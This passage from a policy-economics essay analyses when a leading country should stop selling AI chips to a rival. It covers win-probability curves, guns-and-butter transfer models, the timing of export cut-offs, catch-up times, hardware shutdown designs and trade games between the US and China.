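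Some evidence suggests that governments behave as the formula predicts. Alekseev and Lin rank traded goods by military use, adjusted for how hard they are to replace. The probability that the United States restricted a good's export after 2022 rises from 9% at the bottom of the ranking to 50% at the top. Worldwide, goods at the top attracted half as many new export restrictions as those at the bottom in 2018–2019, but twice as many in 2022–2023, as the security environment got worse. This is a correlation across thousands of goods, most of them unrelated to AI, but it is in the direction premise 3 requires.

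The export tax may not achieve much. In a simulated US-China conflict, American export taxes improve the ratio of US to Chinese military strength by 1.7% if China's military budget stays a fixed share of household income, and by more if American allies take part. If China's government can move money from households to the military, the improvement is only 0.3%, and Chinese consumers bear more of the cost. Subsidising domestic defence production improves the ratio by 11%. A government can therefore have a strong incentive to restrict exports even when other policies would work better.

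The formula also fits AI imperfectly because it measures harm by what the rival's military buys. A civilian company could use imported chips to train a model that the army later downloads for free, and the 20-cent figure would not include any of this. On the other hand, Alekseev and Lin rank semiconductors below radio electronics, since armies can often use civilian chips or stockpile them. They acknowledge that Nvidia's AI chips may be a chokepoint for innovation even if they aren't one for producing weapons.

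### Close races and safe leads

So far the weight on winning has risen while the effect of each chip on the contest stayed the same. Strategic decisiveness changes the effect itself. A simple way to represent this is to let the leader's chance of winning be

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−kg))

where g is the lead and k is decisiveness. With no lead, the chance is 50% whatever k is. If g is in years, a k of 0.2 gives a one-year lead a 55% chance of winning, and a k of 2.9 gives it 95%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper on superintelligence, uses the same kind of curve. It has a parameter for technological uncertainty that works as the inverse of k, so that as uncertainty falls to zero the smallest advantage guarantees victory.

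Alekseev and Lin fit mathematically the same curve to military spending, measuring the lead as the logarithm of the ratio between the two forces. They estimate that k is about 0.5 for conventional military strength, which means that a side with twice its opponent's strength wins only 59% of the time. If k were 4, it would win 94% of the time. This comparison gives a rough idea of how much more decisive AI would have to be than ordinary military spending to nearly settle a contest by itself.

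A supplier deciding on one shipment needs to know how much a small change in its lead matters, which is the slope of the curve, kp(1−p). Higher decisiveness raises k, so each bit of lead counts for more. But it also makes the outcome more certain, which shrinks p(1−p) and leaves the supplier less to lose from the shipment.

The table assumes a sale that shrinks the lead by 0.001, and a prize of $80 trillion.

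| Lead | Decisiveness | Leader's chance of winning | Marginal value of lead | Cost of the sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 52% | 0.25 | $20 billion |
| 0.1 | 4 | 60% | 0.96 | $77 billion |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 0.20 | $16 billion |
| 1 | 4 | 98% | 0.07 | $6 billion |

If the sale earns $20 billion, a supplier in a close race breaks even when decisiveness is 1 and should refuse when it is 4. For a supplier with a lead of 1, the same rise in decisiveness cuts the cost of selling from $16 billion to $6 billion. That supplier has less reason to refuse, because a very decisive technology makes an actor that already has plenty of it more secure.

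For any given lead, the incentive to refuse a small sale rises with decisiveness up to a point and then falls. It peaks when kg is about 1.54, where the leader has an 82% chance of winning. With a lead of seven months, about what the United States has now, the incentive keeps growing until AI is so decisive that a full year's lead would win about 93% of the time. On this curve at least, Premise 3 therefore holds over most of the range that seems plausible today. It would fail at a lower level of decisiveness if the American lead grew to several years.

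Uncertainty about the lead strengthens the incentive too. Suppose the leader thinks its lead is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1. When decisiveness rises from 1 to 4, the average marginal value of lead increases from 0.22 to 0.52, because the possibility of a close race accounts for most of the average. Governments probably face this kind of uncertainty, because rivals keep their models secret.

A safe lead is also reassuring only when sales are small. With decisiveness at 4, a leader that lets its lead fall from 1 to 0.9 lowers its chance of winning by 0.9 percentage points. If it keeps selling until its lead is gone, the final drop from 0.1 to zero lowers that chance by 9.9 points, about eleven times as much. Each sale can seem harmless on its own, but together they can reduce the chance of winning from 98% to 50%. A supplier that assesses one licence at a time could easily miss this, especially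 if the effects of earlier shipments take a year or two to appear.

### A model in which a large gap leads to refusal

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) seems to find the opposite. In its model, the leading country is most likely to block technology transfers when the other country is far behind, and willingly helps a country that has nearly caught up.

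The model is a game with two stages and two countries. In the first stage, the leader decides whether to offer its technology and the laggard decides whether to accept it. In the second, each country divides its resources between arms ("guns") and consumer goods ("butter"). Better technology makes a country more productive at both. Each country keeps its own butter if peace follows, but if conflict follows, all the butter goes into a common pool and the countries share it in proportion to their guns.

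A technology transfer lets the laggard produce more, which gives the leader more butter to win, but the laggard may also buy more guns. Which effect is larger depends on how poor the laggard is at the start. A very poor laggard puts everything it has into guns, because it gains more by capturing the leader's butter than by making its own. Any improvement in its technology goes entirely into more guns. A richer laggard already has as many guns as it wants, so it matches the leader gun for gun and puts most of any further improvement into butter.

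Suppose the leader's productivity is 100 and conflict is certain. The model gives these payoffs to the leader:

| Laggard's productivity | Leader's payoff |
|---|---|
| 5 | 64 |
| 12.5 | 50 |
| 20 | 42 |
| 33 | 33 |
| 60 | 40 |
| 100 | 50 |

The leader's payoff first falls and then rises as the laggard's technology improves. A full transfer raises the laggard to 100 and leaves the leader with 50. If the laggard starts at 5, the leader gets 64 without a transfer, so it refuses. If the laggard starts at 20, the leader gets only 42 without one, so it offers the technology. The leader switches from refusing to offering when the laggard's starting level passes 12.5. Camacho and colleagues call the position of a country below that level a "low-technology trap", because the leader will not help a country that is so far behind, and without help the country stays behind.

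The trap grows if the laggard can't make full use of the technology. A country that could reach only 60 after a transfer would receive one only if it started above 22.5, and a country that could reach only 33 would never receive one. The trap shrinks if peace is more likely. If the chance of conflict is 50% rather than 100%, the starting level needed for a transfer falls from 12.5 to about 5.

Camacho and colleagues reach a different result from the win-probability curve partly because they consider handing over the whole technology, or as much as the laggard can absorb, whereas the marginal value of lead applies to one more shipment. On the same curve, with decisiveness at 4, giving away the entire lead lowers a leader's chance of winning by 10 percentage points if its lead is 0.1 and by 48 points if its lead is 1. When the whole lead is transferred, a larger gap gives the leader more reason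 to refuse in both models.

The rest comes from what the two sides are fighting over. In the break-even rule the prize is fixed, so whatever helps the rival hurts the supplier. In the guns-and-butter game the prize includes the rival's own output, so the leader can win more by fighting a richer rival. Once the laggard is rich enough to match the leader's guns, further transfers don't change the balance of power. That is hard to believe of AI, where a rival that catches up might gain a direct military advantage. Camacho and colleagues also find that if returns to extra resources in civilian production diminish sharply enough, the leader loses from every improvement in the laggard's technology, so it would refuse to sell to any rival.

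The fixed prize seems to fit the United States and China better. In the basic game, the United States should be willing to share technology with China, which has a very large economy and makes far more than weapons. Instead, Washington has restricted China's access since 2022. The model may be a better guide to how a leader would treat a small, poor and hostile state, which has little to offer as a customer and could put most of what it receives into its army.

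Camacho and colleagues test their predictions with patents that inventors filed in foreign countries between 1995 and 2018. They count these patents as technology transfers, treat sanctions between two countries as a sign of potential conflict, and define leaders as the countries in the top half of the world's patenting. They control for lasting features of each pair of countries and for conditions in each country each year. Sanctions alone have no clear effect. But among leaders and laggards with sanctions between them, doubling the technological gap is associated with about 6% fewer patents, and doubling the laggard's own patenting, a measure of its ability to absorb technology, is associated with about 17% more.

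This fits the theory, but it is fairly weak evidence about why governments refuse. A company files a patent abroad mainly to protect a market there, and it may stay away from a poor country under sanctions for purely commercial reasons. The estimated effect of the gap also shrinks to about an eighth of its size, and is barely significant, when the model leaves out the laggard's ability to absorb technology. The data cover every kind of technology, not just those with military uses. China is one of the world's ten largest sources of patents, so American patents filed there count as transfers between two leaders. The results therefore provide little evidence about the relationship between the United States and China, which matters most for AI.

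### Relative gains

Political scientists argued about much the same problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. They disagreed over whether states that would both gain from cooperating might refuse because one would gain more. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), argued that they often would, because a partner could later become an enemy. He expressed a state's satisfaction with a deal as its own gain minus a multiple of how much more its partner gained. Suppose a chip sale is worth $20 billion to the seller and $30 billion to the buyer. If the multiple is 1, the seller values the deal at $10 billion and accepts. If the multiple is 3, the value is minus $10 billion and the seller refuses. Grieco expected the multiple to be small between close allies and large between enemies.

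Robert Powell objected that this built the answer into the state's preferences. In *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), he modelled states that care only about their own welfare. They still refuse to cooperate if the partner can use its larger gain to attack them later and if fighting would do the partner little enough harm to make an attack worthwhile. When fighting would do great harm, states with the same preferences cooperate.

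Powell's version seems more useful for AI because it ties refusal to what the rival could do with its gain. It also connects the break-even rule to nuclear deterrence, which weakens the case for refusing by putting part of the prize out of reach. The leader in Camacho and colleagues' game also fits Powell's version, since it does not object to a neighbour's prosperity and refuses only because of the neighbour's weapons.

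Duncan Snidal's reply, *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), argued that relative gains matter much less as the number of serious competitors grows. With two rivals, if one gains a dollar more than the other, the other falls a dollar behind. With ten roughly equal states, two that trade may gain unevenly, but both move ahead of the other eight, and a state that refuses to trade falls behind the others. AI is close to the two-state case for now, since the United States and China hold most of the world's AI compute. If several other countries became serious competitors, refusing to sell to China would do less for America's overall position.

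These arguments all take the risk of conflict as given, but selling may change it. *The "Peace Dividend" of International Trade* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) finds that more trade between two countries significantly reduces the probability and intensity of conflict between them. The break-even rule would then need another term in favor of selling. Suppose a war would cost the supplier $10 trillion even if it won. A trading relationship that lowered the chance of war by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $20 billion, as much as the profit in the original example.

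CSIS's *How Trade Reduces the Risk of War* traces the opposing view to Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a state can use a partner's dependence on trade to coerce it, and to the realists Kenneth Waltz and Robert Gilpin, who thought that dependence makes states vulnerable and so leads to conflict. Camacho and colleagues add, citing earlier work by Garfinkel and others, that when countries trade before they arm, the poorer one tends to put more of its gains into weapons.

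Feng and colleagues' result is about trade in general and may not carry over to AI chips. Exporting cars and food to a rival gives both countries something to lose in a war, and neither product does much to help win one. Exporting chips for training AI also gives them something to lose, but it raises Δp. A supplier could withhold the chips and keep much of the peace dividend by continuing to trade in ordinary goods, provided the rival didn't retaliate against that trade.

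## When to cut a rival off

A supplier that has decided a rival is too dangerous to equip still has to choose when to stop selling. Chips already sold keep working for years, which is a reason to stop early, but stopping early also gives the rival more time to build its own supply. Whether withholding slows the rival before the contest is over (premise 4) depends on which effect is larger by then.

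DeepSeek shows both effects. Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, write that the company probably trained its 2025 models partly on Nvidia chips imported before US controls tightened in 2023. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), DeepSeek reportedly used a few thousand H800 chips, which have limited bandwidth, and compensated by changing how it divided work among them.

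### The stock of chips on the decisive date

Suppose a rival imports 1 million AI chips a year and each chip lasts four years, so it has 4 million at any time. After a cut-off, it makes 0.3 million chips of its own in the first year, 0.6 million in the second, 0.9 million in the third and so on. The table shows its chip stock, in millions, on the date AI becomes decisive.

| Cut-off before the decisive date | Imported chips still working | Own chips | Total |
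|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 year | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 2.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 3 years | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 4 years | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 years | 0 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

The best time to cut the rival off is three years before AI becomes strategically decisive. A ban that starts five years before that point leaves the rival with more chips than if the supplier had never stopped selling.

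The first year of denial reduces the rival's stock by 0.7 million chips, the second by 0.4 million and the third by only 0.1 million. Adding a fourth year by starting earlier shrinks the total reduction by 0.2 million, because the rival's factories then produce 1.2 million chips a year, more than it used to import. An extra year of denial helps only while the rival's annual output is still below its former imports.

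Higher stakes therefore bring the cut-off forward only up to a point. Under the break-even rule, a larger prize always makes a harmful sale less attractive. In this example, a large enough prize would justify giving up a third year of sales to remove 0.1 million chips, which a supplier with less at stake would not do. But no prize would justify giving up a fourth year, because the rival would end up stronger.

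Counting chips on a single date suits a sudden contest, such as a cyber attack in a crisis. If the outcome depends on years of research, computing power in earlier years matters too. Adding up the rival's stock at the end of each of the last five years gives 20 million with no cut-off, 17 million with a cut-off three years ahead and 16 million with one four years ahead. By this measure, the supplier should stop selling four years ahead instead of three.

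### How the best date moves

The next table changes one assumption at a time. The figures are again the rival's stock in millions, except in the last column, which shows how many years ahead a cut-off does the most damage.

| Assumption | 1 year | 2 years | 3 years | 4 years | 5 years | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 4.2 | 3 |
| Own output grows by 0.2 million a year | 3.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4 |
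| Own output grows by 0.5 million a year | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 7.0 | 1 or 2 |
| Own output stops growing at 1 million | 3.3 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3 or 4 |
| Chips last three years | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3 |
| Smuggling adds 0.1 million, then 0.2 million, and so on | 3.4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 2 |
| Rival starts building a year before the ban | 3.9 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2 |

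The growth of the rival's own output matters most. Shorter chip life doesn't change the best date but makes the ban more effective. If chips last three years, the best cut-off removes 40% of the stock instead of 30%. The quality of the rival's chips also matters. Phillips-Robins and Tan report that Nvidia's H200 has about 32% more processing power than Huawei's 910C, the best Chinese chip at the time. If each domestic chip counts as 0.76 of an imported one, the best date moves to four years ahead.

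The ban backfires only if the rival eventually makes more chips than it used to buy. If its output levels off at 1 million a year, the effect of an early ban fades and the stock returns to 4 million after seven years, with no harm beyond the lost sales. It isn't obvious which case is more realistic. Chinese developers would probably use more chips if they could get them, but Chinese factories may struggle to expand that far without EUV machines.

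Smuggling is a reason to start a ban later, because a ban that starts early has to last longer. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of the Cold War controls on exports to the Soviet bloc, finds that such controls expand over time, which weakens enforcement and encourages partners to defect.

Advance warning weakens a cut-off even more. If the rival sees the ban coming and starts building a year early while it is still importing, the best cut-off removes only 0.2 million chips instead of 1.2 million. Chinese companies do seem to prepare this way. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that buyers of older kinds of chips are switching to domestic suppliers partly to hedge against future controls. Government pressure and better Chinese products also encourage the switch.

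This weakens the case for waiting, because a supplier should hold against a ban only the extra output it causes. If half of the growth in the rival's production would have happened anyway, an early ban adds only the other half, and the best date for the ban moves a year earlier, from three years ahead to four. If all of the growth would have happened anyway, the supplier gains only revenue by waiting.

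China's own chip output still seems low enough that denying it foreign chips reduces its total stock. Phillips-Robins and Tan cite a Trump administration estimate that Huawei could make 200,000 AI chips in 2025 and a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 800,000. Chinese companies have reportedly ordered more than 2 million H200s. That order may cover more than a year's demand, but even the higher Huawei estimate is less than half as many chips, and each is weaker than an H200.

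This may still hold even if domestic suppliers take 50% of China's AI chip market in 2026, as TrendForce projects, according to CSIS, because market share is a poor measure of how many chips a country makes. In the original example, the rival's domestic share jumps to 100% in the first year of the ban, when it makes 0.3 million chips and has lost 1 million imported ones.

### An unknown deadline

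Nobody knows when AI will become decisive, if it ever does. Suppose the date is equally likely to be one, two, three, four or five years away. If a supplier stops selling now, the rival will have an average of 3.24 million chips on that date. Waiting a year lowers the average to 3.20 million, but waiting two years raises it to 3.40 million. If the rival's output can't grow beyond 1 million a year, stopping now leaves it with 3.06 million, compared with 3.16 million if the supplier waits a year. Even when the date is uncertain, the best time to stop therefore depends on how quickly the rival can build and whether its output would overtake its old imports.

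An issue brief from ICLE, an American law and economics think tank, makes a similar point about policy as a whole, arguing that the choice of export controls depends on forecasts of AI progress and of China's technological path. Two officials could agree about the danger of a Chinese lead and still disagree about when to cut China off, because one expects decisive AI in two years and the other in ten.

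A supplier could also wait for a warning sign. If it recognises the sign two years ahead, it can still get the rival's stock down to 2.9 million, almost as low as with perfect foresight. With only one year's notice, the figure is 3.3 million. The supplier should get some warning from the leader's own models, which reach each level first, but it would then have to pass and enforce a ban almost immediately.

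This problem would largely disappear if the supplier could switch off chips after selling them. It could then sell until the last day and leave the rival with only the chips it had made itself. A supplier can already switch off access to chips that it rents out in its own data centres. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews several designs for chips that a customer owns. One would put 10,000 small security circuits on each chip. Each circuit would hold an allowance that runs down as the chip works, so the chip would need new authorisation to continue. Together, the circuits would take up less than 1% of the area of an Nvidia H100.

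Nobody has manufactured such a chip or tested it against a physical attack. Ansari cites estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and that getting enough of the chips into use would take another four. A supplier that started today would therefore need five and a half to eight years, which is longer than the period in the example. Ansari also expects other countries to reject any design that lets a single state control the switch. A buyer that knows its chips can be turned off from abroad would have one more reason to make its own.

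### Catch-up time

The supplier ultimately cares about the rival's capability, which can also grow through copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) gives a formula for catch-up time, which is how long a follower would need to reach the leader's present capability if the leader stopped. Each month, the follower's own research closes the gap by a fixed amount, *a*, and diffusion closes a fixed fraction, *d*, of the remaining gap. Diffusion is the follower's progress from the leader's published ideas, models, staff or secrets. Refusing to sell chips lowers *a*, while restricting access to models and guarding secrets lowers *d*.

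If the leader stops when the gap is G, the gap at first shrinks by a + dG a month. The second part gets smaller as the follower approaches, because there is less left to copy. To find when the gap reaches zero, add a/d to it. The sum starts at G + a/d, shrinks continuously at the rate d, and equals a/d at the moment the follower catches up. If that takes T months, then

(G + a/d) × e^(−dT) = a/d

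Dividing both sides by a/d and rearranging gives

T = ln(1 + dG/a) / d

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI automates machine-learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. On this scale, the follower starts 0.0585 behind the leader. Its own research narrows the gap by 0.0016 a month, and diffusion closes 10.6% of what remains each month. The formula then gives a catch-up time of about 15 months. At its initial speed, the follower would catch up in seven and a half months, but about four fifths of that speed comes from diffusion, which slows as the gap shrinks.

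Halving either a or d raises the catch-up time to about 20 months. With no diffusion, it would be 36 months.

These figures assume that the follower's own research stays at the same speed. In Gan's full model, its compute keeps growing and its improving models help with the research, so it catches up in 12 months rather than 15. Restrictions buy less time there too:

| Change to the follower | Catch-up time in the full model |
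|---|---|
| None | 12 months |
| Research capacity grows half as fast | 13.3 months |
| Own research 25% slower | 13.5 months |
| Diffusion halved | 14.9 months |

Restricting chips and restricting diffusion are about equally useful in Gan's main case, where the leader is six months ahead and the follower would take 12 months to catch up. Cutting either the follower's own research or diffusion by 10% adds about 0.6 months to the catch-up time. If the lead is only four months but the catch-up time is still 12, the follower must depend more on copying, so a 10% cut in diffusion adds about 0.8 months and a 10% cut in own research adds about 0.4. With an eight-month lead, these two figures are reversed.

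All of these inputs are assumptions for a scenario. The six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose a and d to match them. A government therefore can't use the results to estimate how much China depends on copying. The results also leave out what each restriction costs and whether it is feasible. Gan built the model mainly to study whether rivals could agree to pause AI development, where catch-up time determines how long a country has to respond to cheating.

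The two kinds of restriction also work at different speeds. A chip ban lowers *a* slowly, as the rival's old chips wear out or become obsolete. Closing an account that a rival uses to copy a model lowers *d* at once, though the rival keeps whatever it has copied. This suggests that a supplier worried about a date several years off should restrict chips first and could leave some restrictions on models until later.

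Restricting models can still provoke a reaction. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) suggests that chip limits and uncertain access to proprietary American models may have increased the value to Chinese users of systems they can run and modify themselves. If those systems improve as a result, *a* rises as *d* falls.

### Whether denial spurs innovation

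According to Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a denial regime encourages smuggling, algorithms that need less compute, and an independent supply chain. A ban also shelters the target's manufacturers from foreign products they couldn't have competed with. In Gan's constant-speed formula, a 25% rise in the follower's own research speed would cut the catch-up time from about 15 months to 13. Denial therefore shortens the leader's lead if the target's extra effort more than makes up for the missing chips.

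The best evidence on effort comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studies an older American rule. The 2007 "China Military Catch-All Rule" required exporters to get a licence for certain civilian products if they knew, or should have known, that a Chinese buyer would put them to military use. The draft rule covered 77 categories of physical product, but after a review US officials dropped 18 and controlled the other 59. The paper compares Chinese firms that had imported products in the controlled categories before 2007 with firms that had imported only products in the dropped ones.

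The controls did restrict supply. Relative to the comparison group, affected firms' imports of the controlled products from the United States fell by 89.5%, and their imports of those products from all countries fell by 55.4%. Other foreign suppliers therefore replaced only part of what was lost. The affected firms also put more into innovation:

| Outcome for affected firms | Change |
|---|---|
| Spending on research and development | +49.1% |
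| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled products | +65.1% |
| Number of active inventors | +30.4% |

Affected firms also filed 41.6% more patent applications in other technologies, so their response went beyond replacing the missing products. Chinese suppliers of the controlled products filed 361% more patent applications related to those products, but this was only a rise from about 0.02 to 0.09 per firm per year. Their other patenting did not change significantly.

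The comparison is better than most in this field, because officials had considered controlling both groups of products. But they chose which products to drop based on military usefulness, the size of US exports and whether buyers could get the product elsewhere, so firms that imported the dropped products may have been under less pressure to innovate for other reasons. When Liu and colleagues matched affected firms with similar unaffected ones, the increases in patents remained, but the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant. Several of the patent results also lost significance with another method, which needed a smaller sample. The data on suppliers come from 2014, seven years after the rule, and some of those relationships may have started because of it.

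More patents also don't mean that the firms replaced what they had lost. Affected firms' sales fell by 3.4% and their capital by 5.7% relative to the comparison group. Liu and colleagues don't know whether the innovation led to lasting productivity gains, and they don't conclude that export controls fail overall. Their results are also weak evidence about AI chips, since a firm can design a better machine part much more easily than it can replace an EUV machine.

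Ma, Wang and Zhu (2025), in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry*, try to estimate the net effect. In their model, firms do more research when they can sell to a larger market, and knowledge travels between countries along with traded goods. They use patent citations to track that knowledge and estimate that a 10% increase in trade raises its flow by about 3% to 5%. They then simulate a rise in the cost of exporting American dual-use goods to China.

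Chinese firms in the affected industries do more research, as they did after 2007, but not enough to make up for the knowledge they no longer receive through trade, so their technology ends up worse than it would have been without the controls. American firms lose customers and do less research, so their technology suffers too. Real income drops by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States. In the 2026 version of the paper, Ma and colleagues again find that the controls slow technological progress in both countries.

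These results are compatible with those from the 2007 rule. Liu and colleagues measure how hard affected firms tried compared with other Chinese firms, so they can't detect a loss that hit both groups. Ma and colleagues include such losses, but their answer depends on a model in which trade carries a lot of knowledge. That may be less true of AI, where a Chinese researcher can read an American paper or query an American AI model without importing a chip. Chips are also useful as tools for AI research, which a model of ideas embodied in traded goods doesn't fully capture.

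The damage to American research is uncertain too. Abiri cites a CSIS study of thirty firms that found no harm to innovation from the semiconductor controls. While AI chips are scarce, a chipmaker that loses Chinese customers may also keep most of the income that pays for its research.

Ma and colleagues also find that the best trade policy for the United States depends on what Washington wants. If it cares only about American income, it should subsidise exports to China in industries such as information technology, because a larger market pays for more research at home. American income then rises by 3.95% and China's by 6.49%. If Washington also wants to lower China's income, the best policy is an export tax high enough to stop the trade. American income then rises by only 1.43%, about 2.5 percentage points less than under the subsidy, while China's falls by 1.05%. Premise 3 predicts the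 same shift from selling to refusing as the contest becomes more important.

### Selling chips no better than the buyer's own

Phillips-Robins and Tan propose a middle course. They accept that the Trump administration wants to sell chips to China and suggest limiting those chips to the quality of the best ones China produces in commercial quantities. American companies could then compete with Huawei for Chinese customers, but Chinese developers wouldn't automatically benefit whenever Nvidia improved its products. Counting only widely available chips would stop a Chinese company from raising the limit with a single prototype.

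The administration instead compares exports with the American frontier. It allowed sales of the H200 because Nvidia had already replaced it with a better chip, although the H200 was still well ahead of anything made in China. A rule from January 2026 lets Chinese customers buy up to half as many H200s as American customers do, which could mean 2 million chips.

Phillips-Robins and Tan would also cap the quantity of exports. They estimate the American advantage over China in total AI compute at 9 to 1 to 12 to 1, and suggest a target of 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, wants to allow exports only while the advantage is at least 10 to 1. If the United States had 100 units of compute and China had 10, a target of 8 to 1 would let China have 12.5, so American companies could sell it 2.5 more. Under Moolenaar's rule, they could sell nothing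 until the American total grew.

Whether partial sales are better than a ban depends on whether they slow China's own chip production. In the earlier example, suppose the supplier cuts exports from 1 million chips a year to 0.5 million three years before the decisive date. If that also halves the growth of the rival's own output, the rival ends up with 3.4 million chips, halfway between the totals under a full ban (2.8 million) and no ban (4 million). If the same policy starts five years before the date, the rival ends up with 4.1 million, slightly fewer than the 4.2 million under a ban. Partial sales are then a hedge against having acted too early. But if the rival builds its factories at full speed regardless, it has 4.3 million chips after three years, more than the 4 million it would have had if the supplier had kept selling freely and the rival had built nothing.

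The second possibility looks more likely for China. Its government pushes companies to buy domestic chips, and buyers already expect that Washington could change the rules again. Pegged sales might still take revenue from Huawei and keep some developers used to American software, but they are unlikely to persuade Beijing that it doesn't need its own chip industry.

Another limitation of a fixed ratio is that it protects a lead but doesn't keep any particular capability out of reach. If American compute doubles to 200 units, a target of 8 to 1 allows China 25, two and a half times what it had at the start. That may be acceptable to a government that wants to stay ahead, but the target doesn't help one that fears a specific cyber or biological capability, which China could reach with enough compute regardless of how much the United States had.

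Any ratio also requires a reliable count of China's chips, and estimates of Huawei's output alone differ by a factor of four. If China really had 13 units rather than 10, selling it 2.5 more would reduce the American advantage to about 6.5 to 1 instead of 8 to 1. Moolenaar wants the intelligence agencies to produce a new estimate every year. Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are suited to the job, and point out that with annual estimates, mistaken sales could continue for a year. Those chips would still be running years after the estimate was corrected.

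## When each side can cut the other off

A rival can answer a ban by building its own chips or copying the leader's models, but if it supplies something the other side needs, it can also stop selling it. American companies design the best AI chips, while China dominates the supply of several minerals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need. According to US Geological Survey estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), China produces 99% of the world's primary gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony. It also controls much of the supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets.

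If retaliation is severe enough, the supplier loses more than it gains by refusing to sell chips, and premise 5 fails. Whether the threat of retaliation keeps both sides trading depends on how each side ranks four outcomes.

### Three games with the same two moves

Suppose each side decides once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to trade or to cut the other off. Each gets R if both trade and P if neither does. If only one side cuts the other off, it gets T and the side that kept trading gets S. For Washington, T is the payoff from withholding chips while still receiving Chinese minerals.

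| Game | Ranking | Example (T, R, P, S) | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Both cut off |
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | 2, 3, 1, 0 | Both trade, or both cut off |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | 5, 3, 0, 1 | One cuts off and the other keeps trading |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cutting the other off, whatever the other does, so both end up with a payoff of 1 when they could have had 3. In a stag hunt, neither side wants to cut off a partner that keeps trading, but each will do it if it expects the other to. In chicken, mutual denial is the worst outcome for both, so a side that has been cut off does better to keep selling than to retaliate. Each side therefore tries to convince the other that it won't back down.

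Greater strategic decisiveness raises T, because a side gains more from getting ahead while its rival keeps supplying it. In the stag hunt above, trading is the better choice if the other side is more than 50% likely to trade. If T rises from 2 to 2.8, the threshold rises to 83%, so trade becomes fragile even though neither side yet wants to exploit a reliable partner. Once T passes 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and trading is the worse choice even if the other side is certain to trade.

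The two sides may also face different payoffs. A country that runs out of magnets can lose factory output within months, while one that loses access to new chips can keep using its old ones for years. The first might prefer to give way in a situation where the second would retaliate.

### The case that AI is a stag hunt

Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that global competition over AI is a stag hunt. In Rousseau's story, hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, though each can catch a rabbit alone. Anyone can run a downloaded AI model without leaving less of it for others, but an owner can refuse access, as OpenAI did to Chinese users. Babic and Wong link goods with both properties to stag hunts. For AI, the "stag" is both the gains from commerce and the avoidance of dangerous mistakes, such as escalation by a country that overestimates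 the threat from the other.

They say less about chips. They argue that selling them makes electronics cheaper for American households and gives Washington leverage by making the world depend on American technology.

However, the type of good doesn't determine the game. A stag hunt requires R to be larger than T, and a country that wants to be ahead might prefer to keep a model to itself, even though sharing it would leave no less for its own use. Chips also differ from models in the respect that matters to Babic and Wong, because while TSMC's advanced production lines are full, a chip made for Alibaba is one that an American company can't have.

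Washington's behaviour suggests that it ranked T above R. It began restricting advanced chips in 2022, before Beijing introduced the mineral controls that Washington later asked it to lift, which date from 2023 onwards. In a stag hunt, a country would restrict trade first only if it expected its partner to stop trading anyway. American officials may have underestimated the retaliation, but they would still have thought they were better off withholding.

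Babic and Wong are more convincing about accidents. Neither country gains if a malfunctioning AI system starts a war, so cooperation on safety could be a stag hunt even if the trade in advanced chips is a prisoner's dilemma. Chip sales could be a stag hunt too if AI turned out to be only modestly decisive, since a small military advantage might not be worth the lost revenue and minerals.

### The repeated game

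Countries that trade year after year have a reason for restraint that the one-round game leaves out. Suppose each side trades until the other cuts it off, and then never trades with it again. Let δ be the weight a side puts on next year compared with this year. Permanent trade is worth R/(1 − δ). Cutting off first brings T this year and P in every later year, so trade lasts if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ)

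Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With R at 3, P at 1 and T at 5, the threshold is 0.50. Raising T to 9 lifts it to 0.75. A government that gives next year a weight of 0.95 would keep trading in both cases.

But as AI nears strategic decisiveness, the two sides may have less future trade to protect. If there is a 30% chance each year that AI settles the contest and ends the game, the weight falls from 0.95 to 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. Trade then survives if T is 5 but fails if T is 9.

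| T | Minimum weight on the future | Highest yearly chance of settlement that trade survives |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.50 | 47% |
| 7 | 0.67 | 30% |
| 9 | 0.75 | 21% |
| 13 | 0.83 | 12% |

Decisiveness therefore weakens restraint in two ways, by making the first cut-off more valuable and by making later retaliation less likely to matter.

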